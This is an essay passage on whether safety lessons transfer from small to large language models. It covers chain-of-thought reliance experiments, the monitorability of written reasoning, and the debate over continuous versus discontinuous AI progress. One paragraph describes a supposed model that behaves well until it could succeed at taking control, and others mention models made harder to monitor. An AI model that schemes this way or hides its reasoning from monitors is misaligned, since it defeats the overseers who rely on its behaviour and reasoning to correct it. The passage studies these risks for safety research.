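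Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tests whether models rely on their written reasoning, using a task where every step has one right answer. The model tracks four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing out the arrangement after each. If the letters start as A, B, C, D and the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2, the correct line is B, A, C, D. Xin replaces that line with a wrong arrangement, such as C, A, B, D, and lets the model continue. If the next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the text writes C, A, D, B, and a model that tracks the letters internally writes B, A, D, C.

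The table covers the Qwen3 models after chat training. The last column counts only problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the edited line.

| Parameters | Right answer with no written steps, two swaps | Follows the edited step | Follows it when its own steps were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9% | 18% | 44% |
| 1.7 billion | 23% | 85% | 86% |
| 4 billion | 46% | 91% | 91% |
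| 8 billion | 45% | 94% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 58% | 100% | 100% |

Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed the same rise. Xin concludes that larger models rely more on their written steps, whereas Lanham and colleagues had found the opposite on most of their tasks.

The rise probably reflects skill more than reliance on the written steps. Across 25 models, how often a model followed the edit correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with how often its own steps were right. Xin's last column is meant to remove this effect, and a trend remains in it. But a model that got the first few swaps right can still get the rest wrong, and it then counts as not following the edit. The rate of return to the true arrangement is more informative, because returning would mean that a model was ignoring the text. No model did so more than 6 percent of the time. On this task, then, even the smallest models seem to depend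 on what they wrote, but they are bad at continuing from it.

Both sets of results make sense if what matters is whether the model can solve the problem without writing out its reasoning. With four or more swaps and no written steps, none of the capable models did better than guessing, so they needed the steps to compute the answer. With two swaps, success without written steps rose from 9 percent to 58 percent as the Qwen3 models grew. Science questions are more like the two-swap problems. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes could read the final answer to general-knowledge questions from a model's activations earlier in its reasoning as size increased from 1.5 billion parameters, although results were similar for models from 7 to 32 billion. With the smaller models, someone reading the text was less far behind the probe in identifying the answer.

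On this account, models can do more tasks without written reasoning as they grow. A larger model may still write out its reasoning for such a task, but the text is no longer part of the computation, and the accuracy of the final answers doesn't reveal the change. The lesson that reading the reasoning catches bad plans would therefore transfer from a small model to a large one for long serial tasks but not for short ones, and the length at which it starts to hold would increase as models grow. Xin tested models only up to 14 billion parameters, and much larger ones may track more than two swaps internally.

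Size is not the only influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares how often 12 open reasoning models acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers. Size explained only 7 percent of the variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters acknowledged the hints 56 and 81 percent of the time. Acknowledging hints is different from depending on written steps, because a model can depend on its steps and still leave out what prompted them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that a training procedure made models' reasoning more informative and made it affect the outcome more often, even in models that earlier training had deliberately made harder to monitor. Xin found almost no difference between Qwen3 models before and after chat training once they had 4 billion parameters or more, but the two findings are compatible because ordinary chat training does not aim to make reasoning more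 informative or influential. A developer who wants the lesson to transfer may be able to train for it.

### Continuity, and what people mean by it

Researchers disagree about whether lessons transfer partly because they have different expectations of how AI progresses. In his essay *Continuity Assumptions*, Jan Kulveit says he thinks many disagreements about safety come from different intuitions about whether AI progresses in discrete steps or along a continuous curve, however steep. If progress comes in steps, then "empirical trends, alignment techniques, etc usually don't generalise across the categorical boundary". If it is continuous, there will be systems in between, such as a model that tries to deceive people and is bad at it. Researchers could notice such a model, learn from it and slow down. Kulveit adds that continuity does not solve alignment and may make some problems harder.

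One reply to the essay quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had written in 2018 that he thought the main disagreement was whether progress would come from existing systems improving along their curves or from new ones "coming online on qualitatively steeper improvement curves", rather than whether a single system would make sudden leaps. Neural networks give this view some support, since differences between model families are often larger than differences between sizes. Continuity helps only if people can react before the change is over, and another commenter objected that a curve steep enough to go from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in a day is as bad as a step.

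In his 2022 essay series *More Is Different for AI*, Jacob Steinhardt expects scaling to produce qualitative changes that current trends do not predict, but he also argues that empirical findings carry over surprisingly far.

The exchange that comes closest to addressing mechanisms was in December 2022, between Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Gabriel Alfour of the company Conjecture. Alfour feared that models would start to represent knowledge and values in a qualitatively different way, without anyone predicting it, and that this would break the tools for reading them. Christiano answered that "an ML model is constantly representing information in new and changing ways". He argued that if such shifts are frequent, researchers can study them in models that are not yet dangerous, and that anyone who expects only one shift should explain why it would happen just when models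 become dangerous. He also advised choosing safety methods that have no particular reason to fail at that moment.

The experiments on small networks favor Christiano's view of how often such shifts happen. Mechanisms change in grokking, in attention heads that take up new functions, and probably in the use of written reasoning, and researchers have studied all of these changes in harmless models. They have been much less successful at predicting when a shift will happen, which was Alfour's concern.

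The same dispute returned in 2025, when Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects responses from reviewers who could not find the discontinuity that the book's argument seemed to need. ("FOOM" is slang for a very fast rise in intelligence.) Clara Collier wrote that most people in the field expect future systems to keep "enough fundamental continuity with existing systems" for present work to be useful. The philosopher William MacAskill quoted Christiano, who accepts that the first critical attempt must succeed but rejects the claim that nothing can be learned before it. Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling untrusted AI systems, asked which phenomena researchers could not have observed in weaker models.

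One comment under the post describes how behavior could change without any change inside the model. Earlier versions of a system might already have wanted to take control and behaved well because they would have failed. The first version that could succeed would then act differently for the same reasons as before. The post's author replied that such scheming is an assumption, and that a chain of assumptions cannot make disaster nearly certain. That is a fair objection to certainty. But the scenario does show that a lesson drawn from behavior can fail even when the mechanism stays the same, since the same computation can give a different output when the situation changes.

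Failed transfers are also more conclusive than successful ones. In another forum discussion, one participant said the most important empirical question in alignment is whether work on one model transfers to the next. Someone replied that experience can settle this question only in the negative, because a failure shows that a technique does not transfer, while a success covers only the models so far and not the ones people are worried about. For example, if a technique had the same chance of failing at every new model and had survived ten in a row, that chance could still be as high as 26 percent, because ten successes would then happen one time in twenty. The assumption of equal chances is generous if the next model is larger or trained in a new way. Successes are still some evidence of transfer. The 100 pairs on which Armstrong and colleagues tested refusal directions make it much less likely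 that these directions stop working at some size below 72 billion parameters.

### The continuity that learning from small models needs

A lesson from smaller models applies to a larger model only if the particular relation it relies on still holds there. This does not require the same mechanism at every size, and a smooth loss curve or steadily growing abilities would not guarantee it.

A probe built on a smaller model carries over to a larger one only if the two models' activations correspond on the inputs that matter. A translation between the activations can provide that correspondence only for a property that both models represent. A claim about a circuit carries over only if the larger model follows the same sequence of steps, at the level of detail of the claim. A training fix requires the unwanted behavior to have the same cause in both models. A behavioral test requires good results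 to have the same cause, which is harder to check because the results can stay good when the cause changes. Lessons about written reasoning carry over only if the larger model still cannot do the task without the text, and this dependence weakens one task at a time.

These relations may fail to hold in a new model without much harm if researchers also have a test that detects the failure and run it on that model before anyone relies on the lesson. For the cases above, repeating the ablations, refitting the probe or editing the reasoning again would serve as that test, and each takes far less compute than training the model. This still assumes that the new model behaves for the same reasons during testing as it will in use.
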